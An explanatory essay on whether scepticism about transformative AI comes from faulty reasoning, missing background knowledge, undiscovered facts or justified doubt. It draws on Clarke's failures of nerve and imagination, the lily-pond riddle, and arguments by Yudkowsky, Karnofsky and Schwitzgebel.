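# Why transformative AI is hard to imagine: faulty reasoning or missing background knowledge

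## What it means to fail to imagine transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, with changes comparable to or larger than those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters disagree about whether and when it will arrive. Some writers think part of the disagreement arises because people cannot imagine a change that large and so give it too low a probability.

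People who doubt that AI will be transformative may have the relevant facts and draw the wrong conclusion. They may lack facts or concepts that other people already have, or the facts that would settle the matter may not have been found yet. The doubters may also be right because the evidence for transformative AI is weak, in which case they haven't failed to imagine anything. The distinction matters because a good lecture helps someone who is missing a concept but not someone who already understands the argument and finds it unconvincing.

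### The definition

The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He thought this left a lot to individual judgement, so he added a more detailed version, under which AI counts if it meets any one of three conditions:

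- It can do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, and that technology goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It is a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and it becomes the main driver of the transition itself.

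Transformative AI does not need to do everything a person can do (the usual meaning of "artificial general intelligence"), let alone far exceed people in nearly every domain ("superintelligence"). A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities. Pointing to something machines can't do is therefore an argument against transformative AI only if AI would need that ability to have such an effect.

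Five years later, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky described transformative AI more loosely as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He focused on systems that could automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions of "transformative AI" and finds all four somewhat ambiguous. It is unclear, for instance, what would count as a radical change to welfare, wealth or power. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, because they have heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. To show the intended size, he charted six measures of human empowerment and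 well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Two people can therefore give very different probabilities for "transformative AI" without disagreeing about what AI will do, if one of them has only a better office assistant in mind.

### Forecasting error

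A forecasting error is the gap between the probability a person gave an event and what then happened. A common measure, the Brier score, squares that gap, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave 10% to an event that happened scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and someone who gave it 90% scores 0.01. It takes many forecasts to tell whether a forecaster is making mistakes, because events with a probability of 10% happen one time in ten, and a person who said 10% has made no mistake when one does.

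The bias-information-noise model of forecasts separates different kinds of failure to imagine transformative AI. With θ for the forecast and T for the true value, *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023) defines bias as E[θ − T], the average amount by which forecasts run too high or too low, and information as cov(θ, T), how much forecasts rise and fall with the truth. Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the truth. Averaging many forecasts reduces noise but does not necessarily reduce bias or add information, so the average answer in a survey can still reflect a bias or a gap in knowledge that all the respondents share.

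Similar improvements in score can also have different sources. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared language models trained to forecast under different reward rules. One rule improved scores mainly by correcting bias and another mainly by adding information, while under two others extra noise offset part of the gains.

### What people mean by "hard to imagine"

Someone who calls transformative AI hard to imagine may mean that nothing comes to mind, or only something much smaller. This was true of the people Muehlhauser describes.

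Some people can picture transformative AI and still find it absurd. Karnofsky says a common reaction to his forecasts, and his own at first, is that the claim is so wild that the arguments for it had better be really good. This may be no more than the absurdity heuristic, the habit of treating a claim as improbable because it is unlike anything familiar. Europeans could picture a black swan, but they used it as a simile for the impossible from Roman times until a Dutch expedition found black swans in Western Australia in the late 17th century (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016, *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*).

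Then there are people who accept that the machines are coming and cannot say what would follow. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke is a good example. In an article of about 1970 on life in the year 2001, Clarke named two developments that "make any discussion of the future meaningless". One was contact with intelligent extraterrestrials. The other was ultra-intelligent machines, which he expected would probably exist by 2001. He then spent the rest of the article on home-delivered dehydrated meals, whale ranching and specially bred animal servants, all of them in a 2001 without the machines he had just called probable. (His date turned out to be wrong.)

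These difficulties affect forecasts differently. A forecaster who finds the idea absurd will give it a lower probability. One who pictures something too small may well give a higher probability, because they are estimating the chance of something easier to achieve. Not knowing what would follow need not affect the probability, as Clarke's own case shows, but it makes planning very hard.

### Clarke's two failures, and the case they leave out

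Clarke sorted failed predictions into two classes in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Fabius Maximus' blog post *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints the chapter on one of them, which he called the failure of nerve. In this kind of failure, a forecaster has "all the relevant facts" but cannot see what must follow from them. Clarke thought this was the more common failure, and his main example was Simon Newcomb, an astronomer who argued that practical flying machines were impossible. Clarke thought such critics lacked the courage, more than the intellect, to accept what their own science implied.

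In a failure of imagination, by contrast, the forecaster handles every available fact correctly, but the vital ones are still undiscovered and he does not admit that they might exist. Clarke describes this in the companion chapter, which Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* reprints, using the examples of Auguste Comte on the chemistry of the stars and Ernest Rutherford on atomic energy. He considered this failure less blameworthy. Comte's mistake was to say "never", not to miss the spectroscope, which Clarke thought nobody could have imagined. A forecaster who faces undiscovered facts can still do reasonably well by leaving some probability for surprises.

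Both definitions depend on whether the facts are available, but Clarke did not specify to whom. This omission matters in his own examples. In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would need a take-off weight of a million tons to carry one pound of payload to the Moon and back. In 1962 Clarke put the correct figure at about one ton. He found no fault with Campbell's mathematics, but said Campbell had assumed a wasteful flight path and an acceleration so low that the rocket burned most of its fuel working against gravity near the ground. The Smithsonian Institution had published the correct results years earlier in a paper by Robert Goddard, and Clarke complained that Campbell had not consulted it.

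Clarke counted Campbell's error as a failure of nerve, but Campbell was missing facts that other people had, rather than refusing a conclusion that his own facts supported. Even Newcomb, on Clarke's account, did not understand aerodynamics. Clarke would presumably answer that a lack of nerve caused their ignorance, since he thought these men started out convinced that the technology was impossible, and people seldom look up what they are sure is nonsense. That may be true of Campbell. Giving him Goddard's paper and seeing how he responded would have tested it.

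Clarke's scheme has no place for facts that others know and the forecaster does not. This kind of ignorance matters for transformative AI because doubters are accused of never having encountered certain counter-intuitive ideas about intelligence, growth and the universe. Risk analysts call such facts "unknown knowns". Terje Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment and management*, separates them from unknown unknowns and from events that people judge too improbable to worry about, because they call for different measures.

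John Maynard Keynes supplied a notation that makes the differences exact, which Faulkner and colleagues set out. Let *h* be a body of evidence, *a* a conclusion, and α the degree of belief in *a* that *h* justifies:

*a*/*h* = α

Keynes held that people may differ in what their *h* contains, but that each *h* has only one correct relation to *a*. If *a* is the arrival of transformative AI by some date, someone's belief that it is very unlikely can be explained in four ways.

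- **Reasoning failure:** she has the evidence *h* and believes *a* less than *h* justifies.
- **Missing background knowledge:** her *h* lacks things that are in other people's. She may be reasoning faultlessly from what she has.
- **Undiscovered facts:** the propositions that matter are in nobody's *h*.
- **Justified doubt:** she has the same *h* as the believers, and α really is low.

Her verdict alone does not show which of these applies. Faulkner and colleagues illustrate a related point with roulette. American wheels have a 00 pocket, which European wheels lack. A gambler at an American table who thinks the wheel is European will call 00 impossible. Another may call 12 impossible because it has come up three times running. Both rule out something that can happen, the first because they don't know which wheel it is and the second because they misunderstand chance.

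### Four people at a pond

A riddle about water lilies illustrates both explanations. In the version told by Meadows (1989), an environmental writer, a lily doubles in size every day and would cover a pond completely in 30 days. On what day does it cover half? The answer is day 29, because the lily doubles once more by day 30. On day *n* it covers a fraction 2^(*n* − 30) of the pond, which is about a thousandth on day 20 and one part in 32,768 on day 15.

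Suppose the first person at the pond hears that the lily will cover it on day 30, but not that the lily grows by doubling. He assumes steady growth and answers that the pond will be half covered on day 15, which is a sensible guess from what he knows. He is missing background knowledge, and telling him about the doubling would fix his answer.

His sister has heard about the doubling, but she still halves the 30 and also says day 15. This is a reasoning failure, so telling her about the doubling again is unlikely to help much. She might find the right answer if somebody made her work backwards from day 30.

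At another pond, the plant is a new arrival and nobody has measured its growth. The botanists also say day 15, by analogy with plants that grow steadily. No neighbour knows enough to correct them, but the botanists could have said that they didn't know.

The last person makes a forecast on day 20, when the lily covers a thousandth of the pond and has doubled every day so far. A friend projects that it will cover half by day 29. The forecaster knows the arithmetic, but she also knows that this lily roots only in shallow water and that most of the pond is deep, so she says it will probably never cover half. Her doubt is justified at a real pond, though it would be cheating in the riddle, which stipulates the doubling.

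Meadows describes how world oil consumption grew by 7% a year until the 1970s, doubling every ten years (the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate). Growth then slowed, as it eventually had to. By her figures, even an Earth made entirely of crude oil would have lasted only 342 years if consumption had kept doubling every ten years. Anyone who doubted in 1970 that oil use would keep doubling for long was right, and the mathematics of exponential growth was an excellent reason for the doubt.

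Real people do give the sister's answer. Stieger and Reips (2016), in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, posed a 48-day version of the puzzle to 2,272 German-speaking volunteers. Of these, 53.0% gave the correct answer, day 47, and 34.9% said day 24. The mistake seems to reflect faulty reasoning, since all of them had read that the patch doubles daily, but background knowledge may also have mattered. Volunteers who had met such puzzles before had about twice the odds of getting this one right, although they were also younger and better educated.

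The lily riddle belongs to a three-item test whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. Sinayev and Peters (2015) point out in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* that people can fail such questions by not checking their first thought or by lacking the numerical skill to find a better one. In their data, numerical skill explained why the test predicts good decisions, and the tendency to check did not add to the explanation. In *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, Cresswell and Speelman (2020) gave the lily riddle and other puzzles to five groups, from first-year students to research mathematicians. The groups with more mathematics training generally solved more of the puzzles, but the study does not establish whether the training made people better at them or attracted people who were already good at them.

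The sister's mistake is hard to classify because background knowledge includes concepts, and a feel for doubling is arguably a concept. She may be reasoning badly, or nobody may ever have taught her how doubling behaves. The practical way to find out is to supply what is missing and see whether the mistake persists. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick did something close to this with another question from the same test. A bat and a ball cost $110 together, and the bat costs $100 more than the ball. The ball therefore costs $5, though most people say $10. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023), most people still answered $10 after a prompt to consider whether the answer could be $5. Even when the question stated that the answer was $5 and asked them to enter it, 23% got it wrong. Meyer told CUHK Business School, where he works, that first conclusions "can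 be very sticky". Some of the 23% were presumably not reading, and the question gave them the answer without explaining it. Still, a missing fact does not explain why people kept answering $10 after being directly asked to consider $5.

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations predict different observations. In the table, "informed" people are those who know the arguments and background ideas behind forecasts of transformative AI.

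| Explanation | Do informed people forecast better? | Does supplying information change minds? | Do informed people still make systematic errors? | Do doubters turn out right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning failure | Little or not at all | Rarely | Yes, much the same ones as everybody else | No |
| Missing background knowledge | Yes, clearly | Yes, towards the informed view | Few, and smaller ones | No |
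| Undiscovered facts | No | No, since nobody has the information yet | Yes, and they share them until the discovery | No |
| Justified doubt | Informed doubters do at least as well as informed believers | Not the doubters' minds | Believers do, by forecasting too much too soon | Yes, over many forecasts |

Reasoning failure and undiscovered facts look much alike in the table, but they differ in whether anybody gets the answer right from the evidence at hand. Some people will correctly say day 29 for the first pond, while nobody can answer correctly for the unmeasured pond except by luck.

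If people change their minds after a talk, that alone is weak evidence that they lacked background knowledge, because a persuasive talk can move people towards a false conclusion as easily as a true one. It supports that explanation only if they then forecast better. Comparing informed people with everyone else can also mislead. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that researchers who answer surveys about advanced AI may be unusually enthusiastic about it. If so, they might expect it early more from enthusiasm than from knowledge.

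Justified doubt is the hardest to test, because it depends on the evidence available at the time, and a well-founded doubt can still turn out to be wrong. One form of it is also easy to mistake for a failure of imagination. Karnofsky suggests that the feeling that a claim is "too wild" often reflects a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Most founders who expect their company to be the next Google are wrong, and the world economy has grown by only a few percent a year for two centuries. He cites an estimate, as of 2021, based on little more than how long and how hard people had tried to build artificial general intelligence. It put the chance of success at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His own figures for transformative AI by the same dates were more than 10% and about two thirds. Someone who stopped at 20% would have disagreed with Karnofsky about how much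 the specific evidence about AI should raise the estimate, but would not have been reasoning badly.

More than one explanation can also apply to the same person. Clarke quotes a Professor Bickerton, who argued in 1926 that a shot at the Moon was impossible because nitroglycerine has less than a tenth of the energy per pound needed to escape the Earth. Bickerton was missing the published fact that kerosene and liquid oxygen carry more energy than nitroglycerine. He also reasoned badly. Only the payload has to escape, not the fuel, so having a tenth of the energy per pound just means burning at least ten pounds of fuel for each pound sent. Telling him about kerosene would not have changed his mind, because no chemical fuel comes near the energy per pound he thought it needed.

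## The argument that advanced AI requires counter-intuitive background knowledge

Writers who expect transformative AI often blame missing background knowledge for other people's doubts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since 2001, supplied most of the argument in a string of blog posts, and Karnofsky added ideas about economic growth and the galaxy. Neither of them lays it out in one place, but their claims fit together roughly like this:

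1. The range of human intelligence is a small part of the range that is possible.
2. A mind can be very capable without resembling a human mind.
3. Nobody can list in advance everything that an agent smarter than themselves might do.
4. An economy that can copy its workers could grow much faster than any economy has grown so far.
5. Every view of humanity's long-run future is strange, so strangeness is no reason to reject one of them.
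6. Most people have never come across these ideas, and nobody can explain them all in one step.
7. People without the ideas judge a forecast by how unlike familiar things it sounds, so they find transformative AI absurd.

If all of this is true, much of the doubt about transformative AI should fade once people learn the ideas.

The list includes no dates, so someone could accept every item and still think transformative AI is two centuries away because they expect the computers or the algorithms to take that long. The argument is meant to explain why people dismiss transformative AI, not to show that it will come soon.

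Transformative AI also does not depend on the claims about superhuman minds. A doubter who rejects everything Yudkowsky believes about superintelligence would still have to consider the possibility of AI that merely does the work of human scientists, cheaply and in bulk.

### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end of a scale of intelligence that extends far beyond Einstein, whereas everyday experience suggests a scale that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. He argues that Einstein's brain and the village idiot's have the same parts, apart from some minor genetic tuning, while a chimpanzee's brain differs from both by much more. He also thinks the human brain is poorly suited to science, since people have trillions of synapses but need their full concentration to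 multiply two three-digit numbers.

One way to underestimate advanced AI is to think of intelligence on the everyday scale, where "smarter than human" suggests a slightly better Einstein.

The diagram measures the distance between brain designs, but a forecaster needs to know how differently the minds perform and how much engineering it takes to get a machine from one level to the next. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence for AI forecasting, argues in *The range of human intelligence* that the human range is substantial compared with the space below it. In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015), Katja Grace of the same group describes how chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner level to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The blogger Scott Alexander found her evidence very convincing, and he concludes in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The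 Rising Mouse* (2017) that computers have taken decades to cross the human range in many fields. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* adds that in many tasks the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world.

Alexander discusses Grace's explanation that people may differ in ability largely because they carry different loads of harmful mutations. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, even if the machine was hard to design and adding a random part wouldn't improve it. Brains with almost the same design could therefore perform very differently, and their similarity would be a poor guide to how hard it is to build a machine that matches the better one. Alexander wasn't fully satisfied, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed to him immeasurably bigger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

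The chess and Go results are evidence against the idea that a machine must advance quickly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein because the two brains are so alike. Grace and Alexander wrote before large language models, so their evidence covers older and narrower programs. The results are compatible with the claim that intelligence could go far beyond Einstein's, which AI Impacts deliberately does not address.

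Yudkowsky's best-known encounter with a doubter fits the missing-knowledge explanation badly. At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at the diagram and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a "cultural gap", because he had learned at the age of twelve about Jupiter Brains, imaginary computers the size of a planet. But Hofstadter had been writing about minds and machines since the 1970s, so he did not lack ideas about intelligence. A reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog that first carried the post, asked whether Hofstadter had explained his remark, and suggested that he might think the village idiot is closer to a chimpanzee than to Einstein.

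In the same post, Yudkowsky acknowledges that drawing conclusions from science fiction is a fallacy, though he suspects that reading it helps people see beyond their own era. He has also met people who never read science fiction but can imagine other worlds well, and science fiction fans who "don't get it", and he wishes he knew what "it" was. If exposure to the ideas is neither necessary nor sufficient, something else must partly explain why some people can imagine other worlds and others can't.

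### Whether intelligence lies on one scale

Other critics reject the idea that intelligence can be placed on a single line. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers more kinds of goals and environments. There are a great many kinds of both, and they think any way of weighing them against each other would be arbitrary. If one formula gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible formula would give a very different number. They also point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a single quantity that grows.

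Suppose that one system scores 9 at mathematics and 2 at handling people, while another scores 5 at both. With equal weights, the mathematical system has the higher average, 5.5 to 5. If handling people counts for 70% of the total, it has the lower one, 4.1 to 5. The systems are the same in both cases, so which one is smarter depends on how the two skills are weighted.

Suppose a third system scores 9 at both. It then beats the others whatever the weights. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares make roughly this argument in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that two siblings may be hard to compare if each is better at one thing, but that it becomes silly to insist they are level if one is better at two thousand things. They think it is enough to see that AI systems are getting better at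 an ever-wider range of skills. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, more bluntly calls the objection a quibble, like scoffing at larger-than-human machines because "largeness" is ill-defined.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that machines will ever be better than people at nearly everything. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as brains and computers differ in design. How much this counts against transformative AI depends on which advantages people keep. If people stay better at, say, judging social situations but not at chemistry, physics or engineering, AI could still drive a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution. The objection is much more serious if research depends on one of the advantages people keep.

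Schwitzgebel rejects the diagram that introduces the argument but accepts a weaker form of its conclusion. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligent AI would bring a significant chance of human extinction. He doesn't share their near-certainty, partly because people might design such an AI to be humble and cautious.

Schwitzgebel's paper with Chilson also supports the claim that a capable mind need not resemble a human one. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it mixes superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. For example, researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 showed that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, though critics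 had taken such failures as proof that the software understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a single bizarre mistake and a high IQ test score are both poor evidence of whether a system has general intelligence. They also cite the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who wait for AI to behave just like a human before they expect superintelligence may be caught off guard.

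A mind can be strange or superior without being both. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that writers use "alien" for several properties of AI. Under some definitions of intelligence, a machine can be radically non-human and still comparable with people in planning, learning or scientific ability. So someone can accept that minds may differ greatly from ours without accepting Yudkowsky's long line, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do.

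### What a smarter agent would do

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) explains why we may be unable to say in detail how an AI would bring about the changes that forecasters describe. People often treat the lack of a detailed answer as a reason to think it couldn't. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our own minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, since anyone who could predict its every move could play at least as well by making those moves. Away from the board it is easily containable, since the novice can be sure that it won't knock the pieces over.

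In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent knows facts that we don't and uses them in ways we wouldn't recognise as solutions. Yudkowsky imagines people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over its surfaces, but they couldn't tell from a sketch of an air conditioner that it would work without an explanation or a demonstration.

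There are limits to what greater intelligence can achieve. Even a perfect player can only draw at tic-tac-toe against a person who knows the basic strategies, because the game is small enough for people to play perfectly too. An AI would also be bound by the laws of physics. And a novice can be confident of losing to the chess program without knowing how, but his confidence is based on its record against other players. An AI that is better than people at nearly everything has no comparable record in the wider world. Cognitive uncontainability therefore weakens the objection "I can't see how it would do that", but it is not evidence that the AI would succeed.

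In *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson raised the more general question of whether people over- or underestimate the probability of scenarios that are easy to imagine. He had been reading Will Wilkinson's complaint about a writer who found it "easy to imagine" a coming Democratic majority. Wilkinson replied that it is just as easy to imagine that the Kaiser won the Great War. Hanson left the question open, but a commenter partly answered it by observing that an argument from being unable to imagine something is an argument from a failed search.

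How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let *p* be the probability a person gives at the start to there being some way for an AI to do a certain thing, and *d* the chance that her search would have found a way if one existed. After she has looked and found nothing, the probability should be

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Failing to imagine how something could be done is very weak evidence that it is impossible if the person lacks the necessary background knowledge. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that a way exists. If she thinks for five minutes, with a one-in-ten chance of finding any way that exists, and fails, her confidence should fall only to 47%. If experts search for years with a nine-in-ten chance and fail, it should fall to 9%. The 11th-century householder lacked the physics, so his chance would have been practically zero however long he thought.

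The same formula applies to believers. Someone who can't imagine anything that would stop a superintelligence has also searched and found nothing. And people who find transformative AI easy to picture may be drawing on films and novels, or on having learned about Jupiter Brains at twelve. The same reader warned that what we imagine easily depends on our sources, and that we should trust it no more than we trust them.

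The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried about a related mistake in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988), where he asks how to tell "genuine a priori proofs of impossibility from mere failures of imagination". His example is Descartes, who declared in 1637 that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it. Descartes knew the clockwork automata of his day and could see that ten thousand gears would not be enough. The idea of a million gears turning millions of times a second involved no contradiction, but Dennett thinks Descartes could not have taken it seriously. He says philosophers' "sense of silliness" holds them back as much as their grasp of logic does.

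Dennett saw something similar in a debate at Tufts University in 1978. Noam Chomsky began by arguing from first principles that Roger Schank's language programs rested on a conceptual error, but his objection proved to be at least partly a matter of taste. By the end he conceded that the mind might turn out to be a collection of hundreds or thousands of makeshift devices, as Schank thought, though he said this would be a shame because psychology would then not be "interesting".

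This does not show that proofs of impossibility are worthless. Dennett accepts that someone who keeps building after a sound refutation will eventually hear a chorus of "We told you so!", and he expected most doubts about the particular AI projects of his time to prove correct. He attributes to AI researchers the answer "Build it and see", which is a good way to find out who was right, but a forecaster needs an answer before the system is built.

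### Growth and the galaxy

In *The Most Important Century* (2021), a series of posts on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that economic growth could speed up greatly even without superhuman minds. He asks what would happen if people had the Duplicator, a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of a person. In standard economic models, output depends on labour, capital and productivity, and people raise productivity by having ideas. For most of history, more output allowed people to have more children, who had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth sped up. This feedback loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children, and growth has been roughly constant for the last few hundred years. Copying workers would restore the loop, and so might AI that could do their jobs. Karnofsky thinks the economy, which now doubles every few decades,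 could then double every year or even every month, until it ran short of energy or materials.

He acknowledges that economists disagree about how well the historical data fit this account, and that ideas may get harder to find. If they do, growth accelerates only if the number of people (or copies) having ideas rises faster than the difficulty of finding them.

Even the present rate of economic growth is odd. According to Karnofsky, the galaxy doesn't contain enough atoms to sustain it for another 10,000 years. At 2% a year, the economy doubles every 35 years, and after 10,000 years it would be 1.02^10,000, or about 10^86, times its present size. So anyone who expects normal growth to go on indefinitely is wrong. But this only shows that growth must stop at some point, as oil consumption did in Meadows's example. Karnofsky says it could stagnate or collapse without speeding up first.

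His argument about the universe starts from two observations. It looks likely that humanity, or its machines, will eventually be able to spread through the galaxy, and no other form of life seems to have done so. He then goes through the possible views about what comes next.

Karnofsky thinks that AI could set off an explosion in productivity by 2100 and that expansion into space could follow quickly. People alive today would then be at the very start of the brief period in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to populated.

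A more conservative person might think it will take 500 years, or even 100,000. But 100,000 years is less than a hundred-thousandth of the age of the universe, so that date and Karnofsky's would fall on the same pixel on a chart of the galaxy's history, and people alive today would still be extraordinarily early.

A sceptic who says that space settlement will never happen needs a reason. Perhaps it is impossible however long people work at it, nobody will want to do it, humanity will die out and leave no intelligent machines behind, or hidden aliens will prevent it. Karnofsky puts the combined probability of such possibilities above 50%, but he finds it wild to be sure that one of them is true.

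He finds it strange that space travel and computers look feasible while the galaxy looks empty. He would have found it less strange to live in a crowded galaxy, or in a world where those technologies looked plainly impossible. He favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean humanity has already taken the least likely steps towards filling the galaxy. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his mind considerably, since whatever had stopped those beings from spreading would probably stop humanity too.

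This is a good reply to anyone who rejects transformative AI solely because it would make the present era special, since the present era looks special on the other views as well. It is much less useful for predicting when transformative AI will arrive. A person who expects it in 500 years can accept the whole argument and still disagree with Karnofsky about what will happen in her lifetime. The years 2100 and 2500 may look the same on a long enough timeline, but a forecast of 2100 is still wrong if transformative AI arrives in 2500.

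### Inferential distance and the absurdity heuristic

An argument that needs all these ideas is hard to get across in conversation. Inferential distance is the number of steps or concepts that one person must share with another before a point makes sense. Yudkowsky's *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) offers an evolutionary explanation of why people misjudge it. Humans evolved in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, where everybody had the same background knowledge. Someone who had found a new oasis had to say where it was, but never had to explain what an oasis is or why water is good to drink. In such a band, a person who said something with no obvious support was a liar or an idiot. Yudkowsky thinks modern listeners still react that way, and that speakers usually go back one step when they need to go back two or more.

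His example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. This persuades a physicist, who has learned from the history of science how much simplicity matters. Other people find the argument interesting but weak, because simplicity doesn't seem to help much with office politics or a broken car. They decide that the biologist is too attached to his own ideas, and he decides that they are stupid.

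The story about ancestral bands is speculation, and Yudkowsky offers no test of it. The idea of inferential distance doesn't depend on that story, because anyone can observe that arguments with unfamiliar steps are harder to follow. But the essay doesn't mention that arguments with more steps also have more chances to go wrong. If an argument has six steps and each is 90% likely to be right given the ones before, the conclusion is right only about 53% of the time (0.9^6), so a listener who grows warier as the chain gets longer may be showing good judgement.

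The absurdity heuristic is the other half of the explanation. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky accepts that it is usually a sensible habit, because most things that sound absurd are false. He describes three situations in which it misleads:

- **Known laws should override it.** A helium balloon seems to break the rule that objects fall. Someone who knows why objects fall can calculate how fast the balloon will rise, and the calculation should settle the matter. Yudkowsky also mentions Lee de Forest, whom accusers charged with fraud in 1913 for "absurd" statements that it would soon be possible to send the human voice across the Atlantic.
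- **Abstract evidence should override it.** Yudkowsky's example is studies that found no net health benefit from additional spending on medicine. People who reject the studies merely because everyone knows that medicine cures are letting a surface rule outweigh data.
- **The surface regularities do not last.** Everyday life changes so much in fifty years that looking unfamiliar is no mark against a forecast of it. Deeper laws do last. Yudkowsky says that no event of the 20th century, however absurd it would have seemed in the 19th, is known to have violated the conservation of energy.

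A person who knows the physics of buoyancy but still doubts that the balloon rises has the knowledge she needs and is reasoning badly. So is a person who understands the medical studies but rejects them because they sound silly, though her doubt may be justified if she has found a flaw in them. The fifty-year forecast is less clear-cut, because the forecaster may be ignoring what she knows about how much daily life has changed, or she may never have learned how people used to live. Yudkowsky adds that calling things absurd has done worse over the last few centuries than saying "I don't know", but this needs checking against the historical record.

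Inferential distance, by contrast, is a lack of background knowledge. The argument in the seven claims above therefore combines two explanations, faulty reasoning and missing knowledge, which call for different remedies. The two can also reinforce each other, as Clarke suspected of the astronomer who never looked up Goddard's paper.

In *Why is the Future So Absurd?*, a follow-up post on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky offers some psychological hunches about why living through change doesn't make the future easier to imagine. He suggests that people look back and think they would have seen events coming. They read history as a series of steps away from strange conditions, such as nearly everyone being a peasant, towards normal ones, and so expect the future to be more normal still. He recommends imagining history in reverse, with all your electrical appliances suddenly gone. He also suspects that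 people picture a future with only one change, no larger than the biggest they remember, when many changes will happen at once.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Hanson gave a more charitable account of the doubters. He suggested that they may distrust abstract reasoning, which is prone to error and overconfidence, and see absurdity as a more direct and reliable sign that a claim is false. People who know they are bad at abstract argument may be wise to give it less weight.

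### Researchers who already know the field

Missing knowledge is a less promising explanation when the doubters build AI themselves. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023) discusses machine learning researchers. Rob Bensinger wrote it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He cites a 2022 survey in which 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% probability to an extremely bad long-term outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. Only 17% of the researchers contacted replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Yet researchers in the field did not act as though they believed this. Bensinger thinks that few had worked-out reasons for expecting things to go well, and that most either had not thought about it much or saw reasons for both worry and calm.

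One of his explanations is that researchers confuse cautious predictions with cautious decisions. He borrows Yudkowsky's 2001 example of a toll bridge. A cautious revenue forecaster assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer designs the bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. It is likewise risky to plan only for a modest effect from AI, even though predicting one sounds cautious.

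Bensinger also thinks that researchers are waiting for an unmistakable alarm that will never come, because the signs will remain open to dispute and nobody wants to be the first to look frightened. In his view, they also assume that future systems will resemble current ones. Many act as though a machine able to do every kind of human thinking would be like AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, in the ways that matter for safety, though hardly anyone would claim this. And they think about human extinction in the detached way people think about myths, without picturing the deaths of their own families.

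More facts about AI would not fix any of these problems. Treating a new kind of system like an old one and confusing two meanings of "conservative" are reasoning failures. Waiting for someone else to speak first is a social problem that need not involve a mistaken forecast.

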